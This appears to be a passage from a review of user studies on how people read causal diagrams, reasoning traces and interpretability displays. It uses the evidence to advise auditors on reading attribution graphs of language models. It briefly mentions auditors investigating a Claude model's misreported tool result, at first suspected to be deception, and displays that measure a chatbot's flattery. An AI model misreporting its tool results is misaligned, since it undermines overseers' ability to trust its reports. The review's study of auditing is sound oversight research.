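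The same researchers later extended the work to 12 familiar topics, including saving money, choosing a college and raising money for charity. Each full diagram had 12 nodes and 12 to 16 arrows. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer in each experiment on familiar topics.

| Topic | People | No diagram | Full diagram | Relevant path only | Relevant path highlighted in full diagram | Relevant path plus two nodes |
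|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 263 | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% | – | – |
| Twelve topics | 300 | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | – | – |
| Body weight | 253 | 65.4% | 61.5% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Twelve topics | 300 | 65.8% | 65.1% | – | 81.1% | – |
| Twelve topics | 400 | 54.0% | 58.6% | 74.6% | – | 63.3% |
| Twelve topics, people chose their diagram | 800 | 64.6% | 69.7% | 80.2% | – | 77.0% |

Highlighting the relevant path in orange worked about as well as removing everything else. On body weight, highlighting raised accuracy by 14 points over the plain full diagram, but its advantage over no diagram was just short of statistically significant. On the twelve topics, highlighting clearly beat both the plain full diagram and no diagram.

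Highlighting did not significantly improve accuracy on the alien questions (62% with it, 56% without). Given the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of about 13, so highlighting may help a little on unfamiliar topics. It probably helps less than a cut-down diagram, which raised accuracy by 19 points on the same kind of question. This is discouraging for auditors, because the inside of a language model is more like an unfamiliar topic than a familiar one.

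In one experiment, adding two nodes and their arrows to the diagrams lowered accuracy across the twelve topics from 75% to 63%. One question was about Erica, who is raising money online for her cat's dental surgery. The extra nodes showed that public recognition encourages people to give, which should have helped readers reject the option of keeping donations anonymous.

The researchers concluded that people struggle more with working out which information to use than with the amount of information. The highlighting results support this, because the highlighted diagram contained the same amount of information as the plain one. But the two extra nodes may not have eliminated the benefit entirely. Accuracy was still 9 points higher than with no diagram, and although this difference wasn't significant, that doesn't show the diagram had no effect.

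A larger test found a much gentler decline. Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg (2023), in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, gave 598 people diagrams of six sizes:

| Nodes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

Nine extra nodes lowered accuracy by 6 points in this experiment, while two extra nodes lowered it by 12 in the earlier one. The topics and the added material were different, so it's hard to say why the drop was smaller. An investigator should expect each unnecessary node to do some harm, but shouldn't treat 12 points for two nodes as a general rule.

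In a second experiment with 797 people, Korshakova and colleagues found that people were 74% accurate with diagrams that had a feedback loop and 69% accurate with diagrams of the same size that had none. They suggest that a loop prompts people to consider the system as a whole. But the nodes in the loop also carried different information, such as "stay focused" in a question about managing time, which may have improved accuracy on its own.

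### Letting readers choose how much to see

In the last experiment in the first table, people chose which diagram to see before each question. They chose the cut-down diagram 42% of the time, the version with two extra nodes 23%, no diagram 21% and the full diagram 14%. Accuracy was again highest with the cut-down diagram, but its lead over the version with two extra nodes shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant. Because people selected their own diagrams, the differences in accuracy may partly reflect who chose which diagram.

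People were poor judges of what they needed. Those who chose no diagram were the most confident on average and the least accurate. Across all participants, more confident people were slightly less accurate, but the correlation was only −0.15, so confidence explains about 2% of the variation in accuracy. In a separate online experiment on managing type 2 diabetes, people who knew more made better decisions, but those who thought they knew more made worse ones. Simpler diagrams helped people regardless of what they knew beforehand.

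Among people who chose the two simpler diagrams, those with some graduate education were less accurate than those with less schooling. The researchers suspect that highly educated readers trusted the simple diagrams less and looked for missing factors. Looking for missing factors lowered their scores in this experiment, but it would often be useful in an audit.

### What the experiments counted as accurate

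In these experiments, the accurate answer was the one the diagram was built to support. The researchers picked the target, found the path leading to it, and removed or dimmed everything else. The results therefore show that a focused diagram effectively steers people towards an answer. A diagram focused on the wrong path would presumably do the same, but none of these experiments tested one.

Auditors usually start before anyone knows which path matters. For example, when investigators examined Claude Opus 4.6's misreported tool result, they first suspected deception. A diagram simplified to fit that suspicion might have left out the competing paths that turned out to explain the error.

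A rough calculation shows how often the investigator has to be right. Let $q$ be the probability that the investigator picks the right path, and let $a_{\text{right}}$, $a_{\text{wrong}}$ and $a_{\text{full}}$ be readers' accuracy with a diagram of the right path, a diagram of the wrong path and the full graph. A cut-down diagram is better on average if

$$q\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{wrong}} > a_{\text{full}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{wrong}}}{a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

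In the body-weight experiment, accuracy was 84% with the right path and 68% with the full diagram. If readers are right 30% of the time with the wrong path (an invented figure), the investigator has to pick the right path about 70% of the time for a single path to match the full diagram. If readers are right 50% of the time with the wrong path, the investigator has to pick the right one only about 53% of the time. With a real attribution graph, accuracy using the whole graph would probably be far below 68%, which would make it easier for a simplified diagram to improve accuracy.

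Simplified diagrams have another drawback that average accuracy doesn't show. If a simplified diagram is misleading, everyone who reads it is likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right. People who struggle with a full diagram make different mistakes, so a second auditor may catch the first one's error.

The task in *An Exploratory User Study of Visual Causality Analysis* (Yen, Parameswaran and Fu, 2019) was closer to an auditor's search. The 24 participants received invented data on 9,000 crowdfunding projects and were asked which of six variables explained why success rates fell from month to month. Two of the six actually linked the month to success. Participants made their own bar charts and scatter plots without being told which variables were relevant.

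Participants did significantly worse when a confounder directly influenced the variable they were judging. Such a variable can be correlated with the outcome without affecting it, like the state government feature in the earlier confounder example. Yen and colleagues used charts of data instead of causal diagrams, so their results offer little guidance on how to draw a graph. The results do show that finding the right path is hard in itself, and readers in the experiments on cut-down diagrams didn't have to find it themselves.

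*Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) reports two online studies of 56 pairs of concepts. People already had opinions about which concepts caused which before they saw any data, and their conclusions depended on those opinions as well as the charts.

In the experiments on everyday decisions, this kind of prior knowledge was often useful, since people got about two thirds of the body-weight questions right without a diagram. But it can mislead an auditor. An auditor who knows that Dallas is in Texas knows how a person would find the capital, but not how the model found it, and a schematic with a Texas box will seem right to them because the geography is right.

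### Early causes gain importance

Removing parts of a diagram can also change which cause people choose to act on. Kleinberg and Marsh separately scored one question about Daniel, who wants to lose weight. The relevant part of the diagram was a chain in which food advertising affects diet and diet affects weight. Daniel could add more vegetables to his recipes, which acts on diet, the direct cause, or fast-forward through television commercials, which acts on advertising, the distant cause.

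| What people saw | Chose the direct cause | Chose the distant cause |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no diagram | 96% | 1% |
| First experiment: full diagram | 85% | 12% |
| First experiment: chain only | 44% | 55% |
| Second experiment: no diagram | 93% | 2% |
| Second experiment: full diagram | 80% | 13% |
| Second experiment: chain highlighted in full diagram | 64% | 33% |

Highlighting reduced this large shift but didn't eliminate it. If each link in the chain worked 70% of the time, acting on diet would succeed 70% of the time and acting on advertising 49%. But an early cause in a fuller diagram may affect the outcome by several routes, so the researchers didn't mark either answer as correct.

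One plausible explanation is that cutting the diagram turns a node in the middle of a longer chain into a starting point. Earlier research found that people like to intervene at the start of a chain. A full diagram may have several starting points that divide people's attention.

The small "Austin" graph from the pruning example shows why a reader can't tell from a single path which box has more influence on the answer. Along the indirect route alone, Texas has less influence than "say Austin" (0.45 against 0.60), but the direct arrow from Texas to the answer raises its total to 0.65 and reverses the order. An investigator who draws only one route should therefore write each box's full-graph influence inside it. Otherwise, readers may guess from position, probably favouring the first box.

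### Omissions that raise trust

How much readers trust an incomplete diagram depends on what is missing. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022), in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, first asked 72 people what causes various familiar things. For grey hair, the most common answer was ageing, and the least common of the answers included in the researchers' diagram was illness. The researchers then showed 150 other people small diagrams of eight such topics. Some diagrams were complete, some lacked the most commonly mentioned cause and some lacked the least commonly mentioned one.

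On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated their trust in the complete diagrams at 4.27 on average. They gave 3.95 to diagrams without the common cause and 4.50 to diagrams without the rare cause. They also found the diagrams without the rare cause easier to explain and more consistent with what they knew. They rated these diagrams slightly higher than the complete ones for believability and usefulness, but those two differences were not significant.

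An increase of 0.23 on a seven-point scale is small, but its direction is worrying. If auditors react as these participants did, they will trust a graph slightly more when it omits an oddity such as GPT-2's even-number feature. An unexpected cause like this may be the most important thing an audit finds.

An investigator who shows several drafts to colleagues and keeps the most convincing one could therefore remove the surprises without meaning to mislead anyone. For the same reason, trust ratings are a bad way to choose between diagrams.

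The opposite problem arises when a reader expects a cause that the model doesn't use. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest drawing the expected cause anyway and marking it as having no effect. For example, a schematic of the misreported tool result could show that someone had looked for deception features by including a grey, unconnected box that reads "deception features: none found on this route" and gives the search threshold.

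When investigators leave a box out of a diagram, they usually mean that the cause is unimportant, but readers are unlikely to infer this from the gap. When Kleinberg and colleagues asked people why a cause was missing, the most popular explanation was that the topic was too complex for anyone to know everything. People were more likely to blame the maker's lack of knowledge when the common cause was missing (29%) than when the rare one was (18%). Only about one in ten answers was that the cause was unimportant.

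### Gaps that readers fill in or overlook

Removing a step inside a chain had no measurable effect on any rating. In a second experiment with 149 people, Kleinberg and colleagues removed either the first cause in a chain or the one just before the effect. Average trust stayed between 3.90 and 3.95. Participants most often explained the missing step as implied by the rest of the diagram, choosing this explanation over 40% of the time.

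This helps writers of public health advice, who can shorten long chains without losing people's trust. In an audit, however, it could hide the point in dispute. Suppose a model has memorised that sentences about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin", and its diagram correctly shows a single arrow from "Dallas" to the answer. A reader who knows some geography may assume that the arrow includes Texas and conclude that the model worked out the state. The investigator should label such an arrow "no Texas step found" if that is the finding, or "Texas step not shown" if they shortened the path.

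In the three experiments reported in *Explanatory Completeness*, participants read chains of causal events, some with breaks, and were able to detect the breaks. Breaks are probably easier to notice than shortened chains because a shortened chain still looks whole. An investigator who removes a box from a path could therefore leave a gap in the line instead of joining the two ends.

It is much harder to notice that a whole branch is missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. College students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many failures out of 100 each branch caused. Some saw the full tree, which had six branches and an "all other problems" category, and others saw a tree with only three of the branches.

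Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the failures to "all other problems". For one pruned tree, that category should have risen to 46.8%, because it now also had to cover the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, but it only about doubled. Students who saw this tree assigned much of the missing share to the remaining branches, even though the instructions had warned them that the listed categories probably didn't cover everything. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

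The benchmark here was other people's estimates rather than real breakdown records, but this doesn't affect the comparison. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three possible explanations. Roughly, people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That last assumption would be natural for an auditor reading a schematic from the company that built the model.

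In the pruned "Austin" graph, 35% of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes and removed features. If auditors underestimated that share as badly as the students did, they would treat it as about 12%. The students had only a general warning. Printing the exact missing share might work better, but these experiments didn't test that.

### The case for keeping some difficulty

Hullman, Adar and Shah (2011) doubt that easy diagrams are always best for readers. In *Benefitting InfoVis with Visual Difficulties*, they argue that a graphic people understand at a glance can lead them to think about it less. They draw on existing results from psychology, education and visualisation and don't report a new experiment.

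Hullman and colleagues cite work by Natter and Berry in which people who saw information about a risk judged it more accurately if they also had to draw its size on a bar chart or answer a question that made them reflect on it. In another study they cite, readers who had to look up colours in a legend remembered the data better than readers who had labels on the lines, though they answered more slowly. Hullman and colleagues also warn that people who know little about a subject may not notice gaps in their understanding and can become overconfident.

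The evidence is mixed in quality. In the best-known study, people remembered heavily illustrated charts better than plain ones several weeks later. Hullman and colleagues point out that the charts contained only about five values each and that the pictures often matched the message, so the extra difficulty may not have been what improved recall. Much of the research also measures learning and memory. An auditor can keep the diagram open, so remembering it matters less than drawing the right conclusion.

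The experiments on everyday decisions are also evidence that not all difficulty is useful. People with full diagrams had to work out which path mattered, and they generally did no better than people with no diagram. Looking for a path in a crowded drawing seems to take effort without improving the answer.

The more promising approach is to keep the diagram clear but make the reader's task harder. Hullman and colleagues suggest asking people to predict how a process works before they see a diagram of it. Before opening the diagram, an auditor could write down which boxes the claim requires and what finding would refute it. This takes a few minutes and makes missing or unexpected boxes easier to notice. Nobody appears to have tested this approach with attribution graphs.

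Clear graphics can also encourage conclusions that the data don't support. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) describes research by Xiong and colleagues in which people inferred causation from correlations. They did so with every type of chart tested, though to varying degrees, so choosing a different chart won't solve the problem. The arrows in an attribution graph do represent effects within the replacement model, but a reader can make a similar leap by assuming that the original model works the same way.

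Another argument for fuller diagrams is that people regard them as more complete. *New theory on explanatory completeness* summarises five studies by Korman and Khemlani (2020). The studies support their theory that an explanation seems complete when people can picture all its causes and effects as a single connected model. Readers may therefore find a set of small diagrams, one per question, less satisfying than a single large one.

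A schematic with eight connected boxes forms a single model, so it may seem complete even if the investigator left out half the influence on the answer. Separate diagrams could have an advantage here, because each is obviously incomplete.

Researchers who design causal-discovery algorithms, which infer causal diagrams from data, have mostly ignored this tension. Korshakova and colleagues examined 234 papers on such algorithms from five major conferences between 2000 and 2022. Most evaluated the algorithms only by how accurately they recovered the causal relationships, and none tested whether people could use the result. The completeness and replacement scores for attribution graphs don't measure usability either. Adding nodes usually improves these scores but may make the diagram harder to use.

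### Three kinds of simplification

Simplifying a diagram can mean removing clutter, irrelevant content or contrary evidence. These changes can look identical on the page, but they affect a reader's conclusions very differently.

**Clutter** is anything on the page that carries no information about the graph, such as heavy borders, background shading and repeated labels. *Declutter and Focus* (Ajani, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of removing it from ordinary charts. The researchers made cluttered, decluttered and focused versions of six charts, as Nightingale's *The Declutter and Focus Concepts* explains. People rated the decluttered versions slightly higher than the cluttered ones. Adding a focus improved the ratings further and strongly influenced which pattern people remembered.

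Removing clutter is safe, but it may not improve accuracy much. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 39 experiments that found no support for the popular rule that charts should use as little ink as possible on anything but data. Focusing a chart has a stronger effect on readers than removing clutter, so it needs more care.

**Irrelevant content** is real information about the graph that doesn't help answer the question. For example, if the question is how the model gets the last digit of 36 + 59, the features that recognise an addition problem can be left out. The cut-down diagrams removed this kind of content, and their gains of 12 to 16 points over full diagrams on familiar topics are the main evidence for removing it.

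**Contrary evidence** is information that would make a careful reader less sure of a claim. In the Dallas graph, the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" counts against the claim that the answer depends on Texas. Error nodes can also be contrary evidence, because an unexplained input weakens any claim to have found the whole mechanism. Removing contrary evidence from a diagram makes the reader more confident and less accurate, and the fault-tree results suggest the reader won't notice the omission.

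The last two can be defined more exactly. Let $P(C \mid D)$ be the probability that a careful reader gives to claim $C$ after seeing diagram $D$, and let $x$ be the removed item. The item is irrelevant if

$$P(C \mid D, x) = P(C \mid D),$$

and it is contrary evidence if

$$P(C \mid D, x) < P(C \mid D).$$

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the claim, so the same feature can be irrelevant in one report and contrary evidence in another. An auditor who reuses a diagram to check a new claim can't assume that the original choices about what to include are fair for that claim.

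An investigator also has to test the removed items together. Suppose the claim is that most of the contribution from "Dallas" to "Austin" goes through Texas. The Texas route contributes 1.5, and three weaker routes contribute 0.6 each (the numbers are invented). If the investigator adds back any one weaker route, Texas still accounts for 71% of the total shown, so each weaker route seems irrelevant. With all three added back, the Texas share falls to 45% and the claim is false. Pruning many small features that share a role can cause the same error, but here a person chooses what to remove and may want the claim to be true.

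### A simple view attached to the full graph

Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that highlighting could give readers the benefit of a focused diagram while keeping the whole system in view. For a graph with a dozen supernodes, an investigator can draw all of them, colour the relevant route and leave the rest grey. The experiments on familiar topics support this directly, since the full diagrams for the twelve topics were about that size.

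Highlighting can't work in the same way for a graph with 300 nodes and 30,000 edges, because the grey background would be unreadable. The practical alternative is a schematic in which every box and arrow links to the part of the explorer it came from. Clicking the Texas box, for example, would list its features, its strongest inputs and the inputs the schematic omits. The evidence for this is indirect. Focused diagrams help people answer a known question, but omissions can mislead them, so it makes sense to offer a focused diagram and a way to check what it omits. These experiments did not test whether readers would use the links or reach better conclusions if they did.

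Auditors might not use links to the full graph. When people could choose their diagram, they asked for all the information only 14% of the time. These were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a professional auditor should be more diligent. Still, an optional link is weak protection against a bad schematic, so the audit procedure should require someone to open the full graph.

Software can make that check much shorter by looking for the best rival explanation. If the schematic shows a route through Texas, a program can find the strongest route in the full graph that avoids Texas and draw it as a second small diagram. Each diagram shows only what the reader needs to answer one question, so neither has the extra nodes that lowered accuracy in the experiments.

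Someone still has to specify which boxes the program should avoid, and the program can only find routes that the graph contains. It would miss an influence that works through attention patterns or is hidden in an error node. It would also miss a rival route if the investigator had mistakenly put that route's features in the Texas box. For these reasons, someone other than the person who drew the schematic should preferably pick the rival.

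## What user studies of interpretability tools have measured

Requiring an auditor to open the full graph helps only if the auditor can read it. Very few researchers have tested whether people can read any display of a language model's internals, and most of their participants were students or members of the public. None seems to have measured accuracy, time and confidence together on an attribution graph. The evidence therefore comes mostly from related tasks, such as checking a model's written reasoning.

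### Circuit graphs with machine-written explanations

The closest study is of ELIA, a web application meant to explain a model's internals to people without specialist training. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested it with 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of them novice or intermediate users of language models.

ELIA has three pages. The first is a heatmap of how strongly each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output. The second plots the prompt in three dimensions among different kinds of task. The third is a circuit graph of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that shows features from a cross-layer transcoder layer by layer. On every page, a second model that can process images uses the picture and a summary of the data to write an explanation.

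The students answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. On average, novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. These scores combine all three pages, so they don't show how well anyone read the circuit graph.

The novices averaged 95% on nine questions, so they missed less than half a question each on average. Scores this close to the maximum leave almost no room to detect a difference between novices and experts, or between a good display and a bad one. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that ELIA reduced the barriers to understanding, but easy questions would also explain the result. The measured correlation was 0.30, and with 18 people the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.2 to 0.7.

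No group saw the graphs without the explanations, so the students might have done just as well without the explanations. Kleinberg and Marsh could tell that their full diagrams added nothing only because they had also tested people with no diagram. The students also often relied on the facilitator for context, so some of their understanding may have come from the facilitator instead of the software.

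The interviews are more useful than the scores. The computer science students were often overwhelmed when a page showed too much at once, as the main circuit graph did. They consistently praised a smaller view, the Subnetwork Explorer, as "very clear". It shows the local pathways around individual features, much as the graph explorer does when someone clicks a node. The main graph was simple by current standards, since ELIA's transcoder has 512 features per layer, while the one built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has millions in total. A typical pruned attribution graph would probably overwhelm these students even more.

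The students' scores also don't show whether the explanations were true. ELIA checks their accuracy automatically. The model that wrote an explanation splits it into separate claims, software compares the numerical claims with the data, and the same model judges the vaguer ones under fixed rules. In this check, 45 of 46 claims passed for the main circuit graph and 132 of 137 passed for the subnetwork view.

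However, the check can be too lenient. In an example about a country's capital, the explanation included the claim that the early layers recognise key terms and basic grammar. The checker accepted this because it matched the general principle that early layers handle grammar. The claim would pass for almost any prompt, whatever the graph contained, so an auditor would learn nothing from it about this particular prompt.

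Other work on machine-written explanations relies on metrics. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) explained how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence with two names. Explanations written by a language model scored 64% higher on quality metrics than ones made from templates. The six attention heads behind the explanations scored 100% for sufficiency, which means they could produce the behaviour alone. Other parts of the model act as backups, so the heads scored only 22% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers without them. A fluent explanation could describe all six heads correctly and still leave a reader falsely believing that the behaviour depends on them.

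### Checking written reasoning with a graph

A larger experiment does compare a graph with plain text, but the graph shows a model's written reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked students to check step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, judged whether each was correct, and named the step with the error if it was not. The researchers analysed results from 125 people.

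| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were significantly more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The time they took did not differ significantly between any two formats. The researchers didn't ask people how confident they were in each answer.

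Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than any of the four groups. Scores in that column don't show whether people read carefully or were just suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would pick the wrong step only 14% to 25% of the time. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides very little evidence about how often people see errors that aren't there.

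Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for time. Three different measures would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these results are probably copying mistakes. The case for the interactive formats rests on the separate comparisons with plain text.

The graph itself may have contributed less than the 12-point gap suggests. All the interactive formats added a summary of the problem and colours that marked each quantity wherever it appeared, and both the text and graph versions revealed one step at a time. Participants were 7 points more accurate with the interactive text, which had all these features but no graph, than with plain text. The graph added another 5 points, and that difference wasn't significant. No participant saw a static graph, so the results don't show how well a graph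 works without the controls.

### Why reasoning graphs reveal little about circuits

One problem in the experiment concerns a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. The solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies to get 50 square feet. If one box in the graph read "60 inches is 6 feet", a student could spot the mistake with simple arithmetic.

An auditor looking at a "Texas" box in an attribution graph has no such check, because the drawing doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the replacement model is unfaithful. The students judged whether an argument was valid, while an auditor has to judge whether a model computed its answer in a certain way. How sensible the model's route looks doesn't reliably indicate whether its answer is right.

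The more obvious difference is size. A chain of four to seven steps is smaller than most schematics and far smaller than a pruned attribution graph. A reader can check every box in a short chain, but in a dense graph they spend most of their effort deciding which boxes to look at. The reasoning graphs also lacked weights, suppressing arrows, error nodes and pruned branches, which cause many of the mistakes auditors are likely to make.

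The findings that carry over are fairly modest. If an auditor has already narrowed a question to one short route through the diagram, giving each feature the same colour everywhere and stepping through the route box by box may make errors easier to find.

### When reasoning traces help and when they mislead

Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning looked, whereas Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, varied how a model organised its reasoning. They used GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats and inserted one error into some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through university classes each judged all six formats. In the table, "false alarms" are correct traces in which people reported an error.

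| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the inserted error | Willing to rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
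| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did better than a direct answer on every measure, so reasoning traces can help people judge a model's output. But extra structure often made the results worse, and the most popular format was among the worst for finding errors.

Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the false-alarm rates for step-by-step reasoning and subproblems probably represent 2 false alarms in 26 traces and 5 in 24. A gap that small could easily be chance, and the results include no significance tests. The gap in finding errors is much larger, but that comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers inserted errors into the factual problems for only two of the six formats.

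Each format also came from a different prompt, so the traces differed in length, wording and detail as well as layout. A plan adds sentences that a reader has to check, and some may look wrong when they aren't. This could explain why structure often didn't help here but did help in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where every format had the same content.

Lim and colleagues didn't ask how confident people were in each answer, so nobody can calculate calibration from their data. Afterwards, they asked people to compare the formats for decision confidence. Sixteen of the 50 chose the plan format, 15 chose subproblems, and only four chose plain step-by-step reasoning. People associated confidence with a format in which they had found barely more than half of the errors.

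In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether 80 people with university degrees could understand how a model used its reasoning trace, which is a different skill from finding errors in the trace. For each of 50 questions, people read part of a model's reasoning and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers determined the correct answer by removing each earlier sentence in turn and having the model write the later one again.

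On average, people got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to 40%, so agreement between readers was a weak sign that they were right. People who took longer on a question did no better, and neither did those who expected to do well. Few other studies have compared a form of confidence with measured accuracy.

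The test may exaggerate how badly people understand the reasoning that matters. In one example, the model calculates how far a runner sprints in a week, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A remark about breaking the problem down step by step influenced that sentence. Without the remark, the model began its next sentence differently. Such an influence is real, but it may not affect the final answer, and a reader could reasonably ignore it.

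Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about reading a circuit as a story. Readers who see a sequence of sensible labels, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin", may fill in the connections themselves. Unlike reasoning text, an attribution graph shows the connections, so auditors should follow its arrows and weights instead of the order in which the labels make sense.

### Displays of internal activity

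Some experiments have given non-experts a display of what happens inside the model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that displays a grid with a row for each token position and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word closest to the model's internal state at that point. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's to copy that state across and see what changes. For example, copying a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower can make the model place the Colosseum in Paris.

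Sixty-one people without a background in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive tutorial about the parts of a language model. They then answered 13 questions about how language models produce text. PatchLens users got 7.4 right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so the result is inconclusive, though it rules out a large advantage for PatchLens over Transformer Explainer.

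The questions tested what people had learned about language models in general, and none required drawing a conclusion from a particular grid, so the study can't show how well people read the display. PatchLens users complained more about operating the interface (35% versus 10%), while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon and missing background knowledge (45% versus 10%).

One person who tried copying states between prompts said, "I don't think I got it to work". Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher learns something when a copied state changes nothing, but a beginner can't tell whether the result is informative or comes from a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. An auditor new to the graph explorer could have the same trouble interpreting a missing connection.

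PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly. Neither difference is statistically clear. If the pattern is real, working with a model's internals may make people overestimate their understanding.

Before building the tool, the researchers watched 13 philosophy graduate students use a more technical version. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found behaviour that looked interesting, such as near-rhymes appearing in the middle layers before the final rhyme. But one student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", and another produced more graphs than they could look at. People may find it easier to notice something odd inside a model than to work out whether it matters.

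Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a display that people read while chatting. It scores six traits of a chatbot, including empathy, toxicity and flattery, from the model's internal activity. The 246 participants first chatted without a display. In a second session, a third of them again had none, a third saw a static chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. People rated the six traits before and after each conversation. The researchers measured the error as

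$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\left(r_t - b_t\right)^2},$$

where $r_t$ is a person's rating for trait $t$ and $b_t$ is the score computed from the model's activity. They call a low error good calibration, which is a different use of the word from the match between confidence and accuracy.

Both displays modestly reduced the error (by 0.36 standard deviations), and the changing display did better than the static one (by 0.32). If scores follow a bell curve, this second difference means a random person with the changing display would do better than a random person with the static one about 59% of the time. The displays also reduced people's overconfidence in their ability to predict the chatbot.

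However, the researchers scored the ratings against the same kind of numbers that the display showed. If the chart gives toxicity as 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, someone who copies that value makes no error on that trait, even if the chatbot was perfectly polite. These numbers did closely match the intended strength of each trait in a separate test on artificial instructions. But the experiment mainly shows that people can use a chart to estimate the quantities it displays, while an auditor also needs to notice when the chart is wrong about the model.

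An earlier experiment with a static display had less encouraging results. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people designed chatbots with or without a chart of the model's traits. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The chart increased trust, but it didn't change how people revised their designs or make them more confident about predicting the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers see this as a good sign because the chart built trust without inflating people's sense of control. For auditing, the result is more worrying, because people trusted the system more without becoming noticeably better at using it.

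Experts may have different problems. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes 15-to-30-minute interviews with researchers about their experiences and difficulties with mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Three of the four investigators also worked on PatchLens. The results don't appear to be public yet. Such interviews could show where experienced users get stuck, but not how often they draw the right conclusion.

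### Earlier evidence of over-trust

Even before attribution graphs existed, researchers had reason to doubt that interpretability tools prevent mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more. The tools in their study showed how much each input contributed to a prediction. The data scientists often trusted the output too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Lincroft and colleagues summarise that the data scientists applied the output beyond what the methods could support.

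Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simpler models help people in a series of experiments where 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight inputs, and its internal workings were either visible or hidden. People who could see inside the two-input model were better at predicting what it would do. But seeing inside a model made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

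An auditor might correctly predict that a stronger Texas feature will make "Austin" more likely and still miss that the diagram omits a second route. In a study that tested only predictions, that auditor would wrongly be counted as a good reader.

Later studies differ mainly in method, and none gives a reason to think that over-trust has gone away. Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues inserted errors in known places to check whether readers found the exact fault. Levy and colleagues obtained their answers by experimenting on the model, as researchers do when they test a circuit. The newer studies also concern language models, whose displays contain words that almost anyone can read.

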